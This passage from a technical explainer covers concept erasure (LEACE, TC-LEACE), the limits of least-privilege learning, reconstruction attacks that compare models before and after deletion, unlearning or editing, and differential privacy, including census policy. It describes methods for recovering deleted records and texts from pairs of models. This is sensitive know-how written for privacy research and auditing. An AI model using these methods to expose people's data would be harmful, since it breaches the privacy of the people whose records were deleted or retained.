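The averages now match, so the score is linearly guarded. But anyone who knows that a person is a nurse can now read their gender from the score, which was impossible before the repair. (With scores this tidy, a nonlinear reader wouldn't even need to know the profession. Real scores would overlap, so knowing it would help.)

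The general result follows from the law of total covariance, which splits an overall association into the part within groups and the part between them. Let $q$ be the share of people with $W=1$. For each value $w$ of the task label, let $\mu_w$ be the average embedding, $\rho_w$ the share of people with the concept, and $c_w$ the covariance between the embedding and the concept among those people. Then

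$$\mathrm{Cov}(E,Z) = (1-q)\,c_0 + q\,c_1 + q(1-q)(\rho_1-\rho_0)(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

The last term is the association due to the task. It is zero only if the concept is equally common in both groups or the groups have the same average embedding. Global linear guardedness makes the left side zero. If $W$ and $Z$ are associated and the task signal survives, the last term is not zero, so at least one of $c_0$ and $c_1$ must be nonzero to cancel it. This means at least one group contains linear information about the concept.

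In the nurse example, both within-group covariances were 0 and the last term was 0.75 before the repair. After it, each within-group covariance is −0.5625 and the last term is 0.5625, so the total is zero. The only other way to make the total zero would be to give nurses and surgeons the same average score. LEACE would do this to the one-number embedding, which would destroy the linear task signal.

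A stronger eraser doesn't avoid the conflict. He et al. prove that if a release is completely independent of a concept associated with $W$ but still carries information about $W$, it must leak the concept conditional on $W$. LEACE can fall short even without this association, because it removes only one direction for a binary concept, and the concept's signal may lie along different directions in the two groups.

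### Chest X-rays that pass two audits

He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. Of these, 3,196 show a pneumothorax, 1,423 show a chest tube and 1,253 show both. An image model trained on X-rays turned each picture into 768 numbers. The researchers fitted LEACE on one set of patients, trained attackers on a second and scored them on a third. They measured success by AUROC, here the probability that an attacker ranks a random patient with a chest tube above a random patient without one.

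They first applied two standard audits. One trains a linear probe on the data used to fit the eraser, and LEACE passed with exactly 0.5, as its algebra guarantees. The other tests whether an attacker with only the embeddings can predict the tube better than someone with only the diagnosis. About 88% of the images with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. The best AUROC from a binary label alone is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12|\beta|$, where $\beta$ is the difference between these two rates, which gives 0.886 here. The attacker with the embeddings scored 0.804, so LEACE passed this audit too.

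They then gave the attacker the diagnosis and scored it only on pairs of patients with the same diagnosis. It scored 0.771, meaning that when only one patient in a pair had a tube, the attacker picked that patient about 77% of the time. On the unedited embeddings, the score was 0.870. The attacker was the better of a logistic regression and a small neural network, and logistic regression alone scored 0.606.

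The second audit missed this because the two patients have different diagnoses in about 80% of the pairs it compares. An attacker can rank most of those pairs by detecting pneumothorax, and LEACE had made pneumothorax harder to detect. The score therefore fell below 0.886 even though the embeddings still revealed tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. Beating the diagnosis-only score would have proved conditional leakage, but failing to beat it did not rule leakage out.

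The researchers also tried the repair from the nurse example, which others had proposed for medical embeddings. It subtracts the average difference between patients with and without the attribute. After the repair, a neural network given the diagnosis detected chest tubes better, with its AUROC rising from 0.877 to 0.944. Detection also improved with embeddings from two other image models.

### Celebrity photographs

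In the CelebA experiment, linear attackers scored only 0.538 to 0.554 on photographs of new people after LEACE, while small neural networks scored 0.863 to 0.903 on the same photographs.

Neither kind of attacker was given the other attribute in each pair, which served as the permitted task. Adding it changed little, and the best attackers reached between 0.860 and 0.900 when scored within its two groups. The attributes in most pairs were only weakly associated, so the main weakness was still to nonlinear attackers. Conditional testing mattered more for linear attackers and strongly associated pairs. For one of the four models, a logistic regression given the task attribute averaged 0.579 over all pairs and 0.619 over the most strongly associated third.

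### Task-conditional LEACE

If the permitted label will reveal some of the concept anyway, an eraser can leave that part alone and remove only the rest. He and colleagues call their version task-conditional LEACE, or TC-LEACE. It computes the covariance between the embedding and the concept separately for each value of $W$, then removes the two resulting directions with the smallest possible mean squared change. Fitting it requires labels for both $W$ and $Z$, but the hospital can then apply a single formula to any embedding without knowing either label.

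Within each diagnosis, patients with a tube and patients without one then have the same average embedding on the data used for fitting. In the nurse example, TC-LEACE would leave the original scores of 6 and 0 unchanged because they already meet this condition.

These are the AUROC scores for the chest X-rays:

| | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear detector for pneumothorax | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
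| Neural-network detector for pneumothorax | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Attacker looking for tubes, diagnosis unknown | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Attacker looking for tubes, same-diagnosis pairs | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

TC-LEACE restores about three-quarters of the accuracy that the linear detector lost under LEACE, with about the same conditional leakage. Most of that loss was on patients who had already received a tube. The detector's score for distinguishing their X-rays from those of patients with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube fell from about 0.95 to 0.61, while its score for patients with an untreated pneumothorax fell only from 0.89 to 0.81.

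An auditor who looked only at the third row would conclude that TC-LEACE is the leakier eraser. It gives up global guardedness because its output still reveals whatever the diagnosis reveals about tubes. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the recipient is supposed to learn the diagnosis.

In the last row, a neural network given the diagnosis still scores 0.767 after TC-LEACE, whose guarantee covers only linear readers. The guarantee also weakens on new patients, especially in small groups. Each eraser had to estimate a direction from only about 100 examples of a tube without a pneumothorax. When the researchers fitted the erasers to the embeddings being released, logistic regression within the two diagnosis groups scored 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE, but 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. This suggests that the conditional guarantee holds as the algebra implies, and that much of the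 remaining linear leakage on new patients comes from sampling error.

The evidence for TC-LEACE comes mainly from this one hospital dataset, which the researchers had explored before fixing their analysis plan. On CelebA, TC-LEACE helped the linear detector only when the two attributes were strongly associated, and the planned test over all 85 pairs failed after correction for multiple comparisons. Both studies used only yes-or-no labels.

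### What a useful representation has to reveal

TC-LEACE does not remove what the task label itself reveals. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) call this the fundamental leakage of the task in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*. If a company can accurately predict a label from a representation, it can also infer whatever that label implies, which may surprise people. In one set of face photographs, the label "attractive" is correlated with gender, so a user who agreed to an attractiveness rating would also reveal something about their gender.

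Stadler and colleagues prove that if every label has some chance of being correct for every input, any useful representation reveals more than the task label and what follows from it. Suppose that always guessing the most common label is right 50% of the time, and a classifier using the representation is right 80% of the time, or 1.6 times as often. Then an adversary with the representation and the true label can guess some attribute at least about 1.6 times as accurately as an adversary with only the label. This holds for any method of producing the representation.

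The theorem doesn't guarantee that anybody cares about the leaked attribute, which could be an arbitrary, unnamed property of the input. The classifier's own prediction is a simple example of something that the representation reveals but an uncertain label does not determine. The theorem doesn't apply when the input fully determines the label, because the owner could then release just the label and leak nothing else.

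The experiments give more reason for concern because they identified specific attributes that leaked. Stadler and colleagues trained networks to predict one of 12 attributes in the face photographs and tested how well an adversary could infer the others. For every task, there was at least one other attribute on which the adversary improved over guessing from the label by more than the network improved on its own task. For example, a network trained to detect smiling helped the adversary infer whether a person was labelled white. When the researchers retrained each network to hide the attribute that leaked most, that leak shrank, but the leak of another attribute then exceeded the network's improvement on its task, which they call a "whack-a-mole" effect.

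This theorem counts against any claim that an embedding contains "only task-relevant information", which is broader than the usual claim for a concept eraser. It does not forbid reducing leakage of one named attribute, which is often possible. An auditor who confirms that gender is hard to read from an embedding should also check whether race or age has become easier to read.

### Choosing what the attacker knows

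TC-LEACE has a version of k-anonymity's problem, because someone has to decide in advance which facts the attacker will have. Its guarantee holds against an attacker who knows the diagnosis, but not against one who also knows the patient's age and ward.

Adding those facts to the guarantee becomes impractical as their number grows. For a yes-or-no concept, the eraser may have to remove one direction for each group of people who share the same known facts. Ten yes-or-no facts define 1,024 groups, more than the 768 dimensions of these embeddings. Many of the groups would also contain too few people for a reliable estimate.

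Testing is more flexible, since a probe can take any number of known facts as extra inputs. An auditor can collect the facts an adversary could plausibly have, including task labels, public records about the same people and the owner's earlier releases. The auditor can then train one predictor on those facts alone and another on the facts plus the embeddings, and compare the two on new people, both overall and within each group. If the second predictor does better, the difference is a lower bound on how much the embeddings help an adversary who knows those facts.

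## What comparing a system before and after deletion reveals

Deleting data can give an adversary new side information, because an earlier release may still be in circulation. Suppose a company publishes the total of its employees' bonuses. Alice then asks it to delete her record, and the new total is $4,000 lower, so her bonus must have been $4,000. This is the difference attack from the lupus example, except that Alice's request for deletion makes it possible. Encrypting the records would not help because, as Dwork points out about a similar pair of queries, the leak comes from the database working correctly.

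### How one deletion changes a regression model

A trained model can leak in the same way. Linear regression predicts a number $y$, such as income, from a list of features $x$, such as age and schooling, by giving each feature a coefficient. Training chooses the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise the total squared error, often with a small penalty $\lambda\|\beta\|^2$ on large coefficients. The coefficients trained on everyone, $\beta^+$, satisfy

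$$C\beta^+ = \sum_i x_i y_i, \qquad C = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top + \lambda I.$$

Deleting one record $(x, y)$ and retraining from scratch removes one term from each sum, so the new coefficients $\beta^-$ satisfy

$$(C - xx^\top)\beta^- = \sum_i x_i y_i - xy.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging gives

$$C(\beta^+ - \beta^-) = (y - x^\top\beta^-)\,x.$$

The right side is the deleted person's features multiplied by a single number, the retrained model's error on that person. An attacker who has both sets of coefficients and knows $C$ can therefore find the features up to scale. Most regressions include an intercept, which acts as a feature equal to 1 for everyone, so dividing the right side by its intercept entry gives the features themselves. The intercept entry equals the retrained model's error, so adding it to that model's prediction for the person gives $y$.

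Suppose the company fits a line to three employees' years of service and their bonuses in thousands of dollars. Two employees are at (0, 0) and (2, 2), and Alice is at (1, 4). With Alice, the best line is "bonus = years + 1". Without her, it is "bonus = years". The slope has changed by 0 and the intercept by 1, so

$$C(\beta^+ - \beta^-) = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 \\ 3 & 3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

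Dividing by the last entry gives Alice's one year of service. Her bonus was 3 above the new line's prediction of 1, so it was 4.

A real attacker would not know $C$, which depends on everyone's features, but could estimate it from public data about similar people. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, using models that predicted income from US survey data for three states. They deleted one person's data at a time, retrained the model fully, and recovered the deleted features almost perfectly. A leading attack with access to only one model did little better than chance, even at determining whether a given person was in the training data. A model this simple can therefore seem safe on its own, yet expose a deleted person's data once its owner releases the retrained version.

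For other kinds of model, the equation holds only approximately, and its right side is the deleted record's gradient, the direction in which that record moved the model's parameters during training. Bertran and colleagues still rebuilt recognisable versions of images they had deleted from image classifiers. The attack was weaker on some support vector machines, where it did about as well as picking the public record whose prediction had changed most.

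### Attacks that use only a model's outputs

Bertran and colleagues assumed that the attacker has the models' parameters. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (Gao, Garg and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the attacker can only query the model before and after a deletion. The attacker is given two training records, one of which the owner had deleted, and must identify the deleted one. It picks the record whose prediction error grew more, since the retrained model was not trained on the deleted record.

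Comparing linear regression models before and after a deletion correctly identified the missing record 99.8% of the time on each of two small datasets. For neural networks, the comparison was right 80.4% and 72.2% of the time on the same datasets, and only 54.2% of the time on one classification task. These scores assume the attacker already knows that a record was deleted, so they don't measure whether an attacker could detect a deletion without knowing of one.

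Larger language models leak deleted text too. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, fine-tuned two models on a collection of texts, then repeated the fine-tuning without a tenth of them. They gave an attacker the first half of each deleted text and counted how often it produced the rest exactly. The attack amplifies the differences between the two models' predictions. On a standard benchmark called MUSE, the results were:

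| What the attacker has | Phi-1.5 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the retrained model | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Only the original model | 10.1% | 38.4% |
| Both models | 22.4% | 43.8% |

Retraining worked as intended for anyone who has only the new model. But an attacker who also kept the old one could extract the deleted texts more easily than before the deletion. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) finds that images, too, can be reconstructed better with both models than with only the original.

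*TRACE* (October 2026) compares the weights of a language model before and after approximate unlearning, which adjusts a model to forget some data without retraining it. The attack does not need the beginning of the text, and in many of the tests it rebuilt most of the deleted texts word for word. After exact retraining, it recovered only a small fraction. The models had trained on these texts for several passes, and recovery improved with more passes, so text that a model saw only once would probably be harder to recover.

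### When one person's deletion exposes someone else

Alice might accept the risk that leaving poses to her own record. But deleting her record can also expose people who never asked to be deleted. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026), co-written by both of the researchers who attacked Diffix, gives an example that uses the median.

Suppose 23 people each contribute a number. Ten contribute 0, twelve contribute 1, and Bob contributes either 0.25 or 0.75. In order of size, Bob's number is 11th, and the median is the 12th number, which is 1. Alice, who contributed a 1, then deletes her record. The median of the remaining 22 numbers (taking the lower of the two middle values) is the 11th, which is Bob's. Alice could not have learned his number without deleting her record, and the owner only recomputed the median correctly.

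One could object that an exact median always reveals somebody's number, so the fault lies with the median. Cohen and colleagues answer with a task that is safe to perform once. In their theorem:

- A differentially private algorithm can perform the task once with high probability of success, and its privacy parameters shrink towards zero as the database grows.
- If the owner keeps performing the task accurately after each deletion, as perfect retraining requires, an attacker who controls a few records can reconstruct almost all the others. The number of records the attacker needs must grow with the database, but it can grow as slowly as one likes.

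The proof uses a fixed list of counting questions about the database, divided into batches. The attacker controls some blank records, and their number determines which batch the owner must answer. A single batch is small enough for the owner to protect everyone by adding a little noise. Each time the attacker deletes some blanks, the owner has to answer the next batch. The attacker eventually has fairly accurate answers to the whole list and can use a later version of Dinur and Nissim's attack to reconstruct the records from them.

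The theorem proves that a system can meet the standard of perfect retraining and still leak nearly its whole database. It doesn't imply that retraining an ordinary model exposes everyone left in it, because Cohen and colleagues built this task for the proof and the attacker has to see every update. The private algorithm's guarantee is also weaker than usual, and the attacker would have to control more records if it were stricter.

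A more ordinary example is k-means clustering, which sorts data into groups and reports each group's average. Cohen and colleagues simulated an attacker who deletes their own points one at a time from a set of points on a line, which k-means splits into two groups. Deleting a point shifts the boundary between the groups, and sometimes exactly one other point switches sides. The attacker can then work out that point's value from the change in the averages. This happened several times in the simulation.

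### A definition that protects the people who remain

Cohen and colleagues propose a different standard, which they call undeleted-safe. Let $A(D)$ be the first output on database $D$, and $A(D, y_1)$ the output after deleting the record $y_1$. An algorithm is safe for up to $k$ deletions if some simulator, given only the first output and the deleted records, can imitate the whole sequence of outputs:

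$$\mathrm{Sim}(A(D), y_1, \ldots, y_j) \approx (A(D),\, A(D, y_1),\, \ldots,\, A(D, y_1, \ldots, y_j)) \quad \text{for every } j \le k.$$

If this is possible, the updates reveal nothing more about the people who remain. An exact total meets the definition, since anyone can subtract the deleted values from it. The exact median does not, because the simulator would need Bob's number. Stronger versions of the definition cover attackers who have side information and choose each deletion after seeing the previous output.

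The definition allows methods that stricter definitions rule out. For example, an owner can publish a total once with random noise, then subtract each deleted value exactly. The original noise still protects the remaining people, and the error doesn't grow with the number of deletions. Protecting the deleted people as well would require more noise, because privacy losses accumulate over repeated releases.

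The definition leaves Alice unprotected, since subtracting consecutive totals still reveals her exact value. Cohen and colleagues argue that she can weigh this risk before asking for deletion. But people who ask for deletion may be the ones who most want privacy, so an owner who adopts this standard should at least warn them.

### Subtracting an erased vector from the original

For concepts, the simplest comparison is between a vector and its erased version. Because *LEACE* works by subtraction, the original minus the edited vector is exactly the component it removed. When the concept has two classes, that component always lies along the gap between the class means, $\delta = \mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=0]$. The formula then simplifies to

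$$x - r(x) = s(x)\,\delta, \qquad s(x) = w^\top(x - \mathbb{E}[X]),$$

where $w$ is a multiple of $\Sigma_{XX}^{+}\delta$, scaled so that $w^\top\delta = 1$. These are the weights, up to scale, that least-squares regression would use to predict the concept from the original vectors. The score $s(x)$ is on average exactly 1 higher in one class than in the other.

One matching pair is therefore enough to find the erased direction, as long as its two vectors differ. With many pairs, an attacker can compute a gender score for each person without any gender labels. The score depends on $d+1$ unknown numbers, so in a 768-dimensional model, 769 varied pairs would be enough to solve for them, ignoring rounding. The attacker could then score any other unedited vector from that model. In the earlier example where LEACE turns $(X_1, X_1 + Z)$ into $(X_1, X_1)$, subtracting the edited vector from the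 original leaves $(0, Z)$, which reveals the concept $Z$.

An attacker may not even need pairs. Multiplying an edited vector by $w$ gives

$$w^\top r(x) = w^\top x - s(x) = w^\top\mathbb{E}[X],$$

which is the same number for everyone. Someone with enough edited vectors can look for the weighted sum that never varies and so recover $w$ up to scale, provided that the original vectors varied in every direction. This reveals nobody's gender in the edited file, because everyone in it gets the same score. But if the original model is public, the file has supplied a gender detector that works on that model's unedited vectors.

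An attacker who has a person's original vector could usually read the concept from it with an ordinary probe. Comparing it with the edited vector helps when the attacker lacks labels or doesn't know which concept the owner wanted to hide. The comparison could also help against people whose original vectors the attacker lacks. The attacker can't undo the edit just by knowing its formula, since many originals lead to the same edited vector, but could use scores from matching pairs as labels to train a nonlinear probe on edited vectors.

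### Edits to a model's weights

Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, tested a similar comparison on methods that change individual facts in a language model, for example to remove someone's phone number. They argue that the change in the weights helps an attacker even though the original model still contains the old fact, because it shows where to look. Finding one sensitive fact among everything a model has learned would otherwise be impractical.

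The difference between a model's weights before and after editing carries a mathematical trace of each edited subject. After 100 simultaneous edits to a Llama 3 model, Sun and colleagues' attack used this difference to identify about 99% of the subjects from a list of candidates. The attack assumes that the list includes the right names and that the attacker knows the editing method. Sun and colleagues tested a defence that mixes decoy subjects into the change. It moved the true subjects' average rank among the candidates from 51, which is nearly perfect for 100 subjects, to 394, and the edits still worked. Stronger versions of the defence made the edits less reliable.

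*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that comparing a model's activations before and after training on a narrow subject reveals that subject, even when the model processes unrelated text. Unlearning a subject might leave a similar trace, but this evidence is indirect because the study added material instead of removing it.

The theorem about undeleted people is only an analogy for concept erasure. It assumes an attacker who owns some of the records and can have them deleted one by one, and it does not imply that erasing gender from a representation exposes age. The equations for LEACE apply to concept erasure directly because they follow from LEACE's own formula.

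### Who has both versions

Wu and colleagues point out that people who download open-weight models often keep old copies for further training. An attacker who once queried a model through a company's interface may have saved its output probabilities. Companies also keep earlier versions for auditing and to reverse bad updates, and insiders or intruders could gain access to those versions.

An attacker who has the texts and a public embedding model can regenerate the original embeddings, as with the biographies. If a service returns edited embeddings for any text a user submits, the user can run the same texts through the public model and collect as many pairs of original and edited embeddings as they like.

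An owner can avoid some of these attacks by applying the eraser before the first release and keeping the original model private. Once the unedited model has been released, the owner cannot recall the copies others have made. An auditor should therefore ask for the full release history and also run the probes on the differences between versions.

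## What differential privacy guarantees, and how much of it carries over to concepts

Differential privacy is a condition on how an owner releases data. It limits how much the output can depend on any one person's record. This guarantee holds even against a stronger reader, a second table, a voter list or an old copy of a model, any of which can break other protections that looked sound. But the guarantee is narrow because it covers each person's record individually, while a concept such as gender, or a fact of chemistry, appears in thousands of records.

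### A limit on what one record can change

Let $M$ be a randomised procedure that takes a database and returns an output, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two databases that differ in one person's record. $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

The bound holds in both directions because the two databases are interchangeable. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, changing one record can make an outcome at most about 10.5% more likely. Many practical systems add a tiny probability $\delta$ to the right side of the inequality.

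The simplest way to meet the condition is to add noise to a count. Suppose the employer from the lupus example already knows that exactly 417 of its longer-serving employees have the disease, and wants to know whether the one person who has just joined has it too. The true count is 417 or 418. The insurer adds noise drawn from a Laplace distribution, with density $\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}e^{-\varepsilon|z|}$ at $z$. The average size of the noise is $1/\varepsilon$. *A Teaser for Differential Privacy* (Bun, 2017) lists this "Laplace mechanism" among the field's basic techniques.

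With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the published number is off by 2 on average. If that number is $y$, the employer can compare how likely it was under each possibility:

$$\frac{\text{density of } y \text{ if the count is } 418}{\text{density of } y \text{ if the count is } 417} = \frac{e^{-0.5|y-418|}}{e^{-0.5|y-417|}} \le e^{0.5} \approx 1.65.$$

The inequality holds because the distances from $y$ to 417 and to 418 never differ by more than 1. An employer who thought the new colleague had a 1 in 1,000 chance of having lupus can now raise that estimate to at most about 1.65 in 1,000, whereas exact counts would have revealed whether the colleague has it.

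Noise of average size $1/\varepsilon$ is enough here because one person can change a count by at most 1. If one person could change the answer by up to $\Delta$, the noise would need an average size of $\Delta/\varepsilon$.

### Why the earlier attacks don't break the guarantee

The definition covers every set of outputs and makes no assumption about who examines them. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, the standard textbook by Dwork and Roth, notes that virtually all its algorithms keep their guarantee against adversaries with unlimited computing power. An attacker who knows every other record, and considers a yes-or-no fact in the remaining person's record equally likely either way, can guess that fact correctly with probability at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, which is 52.5% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. An auditor who tested 20 probes could report a similar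 figure, but it would apply only to those 20.

Later processing doesn't weaken the bound either. If someone applies a function $g$ to the output, $g(M(D))$ lands in a set $T$ exactly when $M(D)$ lands in the set of outputs that $g$ maps into $T$, and the definition already covers that set. Linear guardedness lacks this property, which is why a four-label classifier could turn guarded embeddings into labels that revealed gender.

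The bound held even though the employer in the example knew every other record, and it would still hold if the employer also had a voter list or a newspaper report about the new colleague. The release can change the odds between two versions of that person's record by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, whatever the odds were before.

Several releases together leak more than a single release does, but the total is easy to bound. When each release uses independent noise, the probabilities multiply, so two releases with parameters $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are jointly private with parameter $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024) present this rule, called composition, as an inherent property of the definition. Data owners often treat $\varepsilon$ as a budget to divide among their releases. Twenty counts at 0.5 each total 10, which allows the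 odds to change by a factor of 22,000. Keeping the total at 0.5 under this rule would take 20 times as much noise in each count.

With a more careful calculation that uses the $\delta$ term, the noise needs to grow only with about the square root of the number of questions. When there are about as many questions as people, this noise is close to the error Dinur and Nissim showed to be necessary.

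The same arithmetic applies to deletion. Suppose Alice's company publishes a differentially private total before she leaves and another afterwards, with fresh noise. Her record affects only the first total, so the two totals together reveal no more about her bonus than $\varepsilon$ allows. Her colleagues' records affect both, so their bound is $2\varepsilon$.

### What no useful release can prevent

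In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a more ambitious goal, that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a database that they couldn't learn without it. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) proves that no useful database can meet a natural version of this goal, because of what an adversary may already know.

Suppose an attacker knows that Alice earns $8,000 more than the average nurse in her county. If a survey then reports that the average is $70,000, the attacker learns that Alice earns $78,000. Alice may never have answered the survey, in which case there would be no record of hers to delete, and adding a little noise to the average would barely help.

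The general proof constructs similar side information for any useful release. From such a release, the attacker learns something new and somewhat unpredictable. A helper who knows Alice's secret can turn that information into a string of random-looking bits, combine the bits with the secret by exclusive-or, and give the attacker the result. The attacker can't decode it until the release comes out, but can then compute the same bits and recover the secret. The release serves as the key, as the task label did in the earlier exclusive-or example. Such a helper is unlikely in practice, but the possibility is enough to rule out an absolute guarantee.

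In *Differential Privacy*, Dwork measures the extra risk a person takes on by being in a database. If a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may raise the premiums of every smoker, including those who took part. Under differential privacy, this isn't a privacy failure, because the study would have reached the same conclusion if any one of them had stayed out.

A claim that "nobody can learn anyone's gender from these embeddings" therefore promises too much if the embeddings are useful for anything.

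### The 2020 census

The US Census Bureau was the largest public body to use this definition. It announced in 2017 that differential privacy would replace record swapping, according to *Intervenor defendants opposition to plaintiffs motion for summary judgment* (2025), a brief filed by opponents of a later lawsuit. The Bureau's attack on its own 2010 tables had shown that swapping left data exposed. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that officials also cited faster computers and easier access to voter lists and commercial data.

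The Bureau left state populations exact, since they determine seats in Congress, and added noise to the detailed tables that states use to draw voting districts. For the data on people in those tables, it set $\varepsilon$ at 17.14, with a tiny $\delta$, and divided this privacy budget among many tables and levels of geography. The factor $e^{17.14}$ is about 28 million, so the overall bound is weak by itself, although each count received only a small share of the budget.

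The noise reduces accuracy mainly for small places, because the same error is a larger share of a smaller count. An error of 2 changes a count of 418 by half a percent but could make a block of three residents appear to have five. The court brief describes the noise as small relative to overall population figures, but errors on single blocks could still be serious.

When the Bureau released early tests, many data users feared that the redistricting figures would be unusable. Republican officials in Alabama sued to stop the method, but the case was dropped, and states across the country drew their maps from the noisy data. In 2025 the law group America First Legal brought another suit over the method and over how the Bureau had estimated the number of people in places such as student dormitories. Loyola Law School's record of the case, *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*,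 shows that the court dismissed it in February 2026 because it was filed too late, then dismissed a new complaint in July because the plaintiffs lacked standing. Neither dismissal depended on whether the noise was lawful, and the plaintiffs have appealed to the Supreme Court.

### The 2026 ban on noise

The Department of Commerce, the Bureau's parent department, then ended the method by order. Its *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), in force since 4 June, forbids adding noise to any of the Bureau's statistical products. The preferred method is now "coarsening", such as rounding or merging categories, and the Bureau may withhold figures only as a last resort. The Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the ban also covers swapping and synthetic data. The 2020 results stand, and for 2030 the Bureau plans to publish a trial product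 in mid-2027 and ask for comments.

The department defends its order on grounds of accuracy and trust. Its spokesperson told reporters that indiscriminate noise had undermined confidence in the figures, but gave no examples when asked. The Association of Public Data Users (2026), in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”*, replies that rounding is often less accurate than the newer methods, and that even critics of the 2020 system are worried. Abowd, who led the adoption of that system, expects the 2030 redistricting data to lose so much detail that most mapmakers would find them unusable. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) reports that officials at an August conference conceded they would have to withdraw entire datasets. A new administration could still revoke the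 order before the 2030 count.

How much accuracy to give up for privacy is a political choice, and the department is entitled to make it differently. But coarsening has known weaknesses. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, describe the order as a move towards 1980 census standards, which the Bureau has called insufficient.

Rounding, for example, protects the new colleague only for some counts. If the insurer rounds to the nearest ten, true counts of 417 and 418 both become 420, and the employer learns nothing about the colleague. If the true counts are 414 and 415, the insurer publishes 410 and 420, and the employer knows for certain that the colleague has lupus. This rounding also adds an error of at most 5, so the 2003 reconstruction theorem applies to it. Withholding figures can work, but it loses a lot of useful data, as Liu and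 colleagues' test on census blocks showed.

### Large values of epsilon and realistic attackers

The definition assumes an attacker who knows everything except one record. Real attackers usually know less and want more, for example a whole password. Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Worst Case*, work out what a given $\varepsilon$ implies about them. Suppose an attacker would guess a person's secret correctly with probability $p$ without seeing the release. After seeing an $\varepsilon$-private release, the probability of success is at most

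$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + 1/p}.$$

The table shows the formula's results for a yes-or-no fact, where $p$ is one half, and for a random six-digit number, where $p$ is one in a million.

| $\varepsilon$ | Best possible success on a yes-or-no fact | Best possible success on a six-digit number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1 in a million |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7 in a million |
| 5 | 99.3% | 148 in a million |
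| 10 | 99.995% | 2.2% |

A value of 5 therefore protects the number quite well but barely protects the yes-or-no fact. Swanberg and colleagues also bound how many people an attacker can expose at once, provided that the people's records are independent under the attacker's prior. They applied the bounds to passwords and personal details in a privately trained language model, and to columns of a table rebuilt from noisy statistics. In both cases, the risk depended heavily on how easy the secret was to guess beforehand.

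Swanberg and colleagues observe that many real systems use values of $\varepsilon$ at which the worst-case guarantee provides almost no protection, and that the systems' owners often defend these values on the grounds that known attacks fail. A better attack could overturn that defence but not the mathematical guarantee.

This result offers little protection for concepts such as gender, because a coin toss already guesses them correctly half the time. Keeping every reader's accuracy below 55% on a balanced concept requires an $\varepsilon$ of no more than about 0.2.

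### From one record to a concept

Differential privacy in training doesn't cover the inputs a model receives later, even when $\varepsilon$ is very small. Suppose a company trains a language model like BERT with strong differential privacy for each training document. The weights then depend very little on any one document. But the model computes the embedding of a new biography from the biography itself, and a probe may read the person's gender from that embedding as easily as if the model had been trained without differential privacy.

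Knowledge in the weights raises a different problem, because a model usually learns a scientific fact from many documents. Changing $k$ documents one at a time multiplies the bound by $e^{\varepsilon}$ at each step, so for the whole group it becomes

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

Suppose training gives each document a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, which would be strict by current standards.

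| Documents that contain the fact | Factor by which they can change the odds of an outcome |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 22,000 |
| 1,000 | $e^{100} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{43}$ |

No probability can exceed 1, so the last bound rules nothing out. If a model trained without these documents would have a one-in-a-billion chance of stating the fact, the bound for 208 documents already allows that chance to rise to certainty. The guarantee therefore gives no reason to think the model didn't learn the fact, though this doesn't prove that it did.

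The company could try to protect all 1,000 documents together at a combined $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 by setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.0001 for each. A simple count would then need noise averaging 10,000, ten times the number of documents about the fact. The same noise would hide every harmless subject that appears in 1,000 documents or fewer, because the definition does not distinguish hazardous subjects from harmless ones, so an owner who wants to remove only one topic needs a different method.

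Differential privacy is more useful when the knowledge comes from very few documents. If a dangerous recipe appears only in a leaked report and two copies of it, a guarantee of 0.1 per document limits their joint effect to a factor of 1.35. But the owner would have to be confident that no other document gives the same information in different words.

### Recovering what every dataset contains

Researchers who have tried to define reconstruction treat common knowledge similarly. In *Data Reconstruction*, Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2025) imagine a population in which every large collection of images includes the Mona Lisa. An attacker who "recovers" the Mona Lisa from an image model has shown nothing about the model's training data, because the same guess would have been right for any other large collection.

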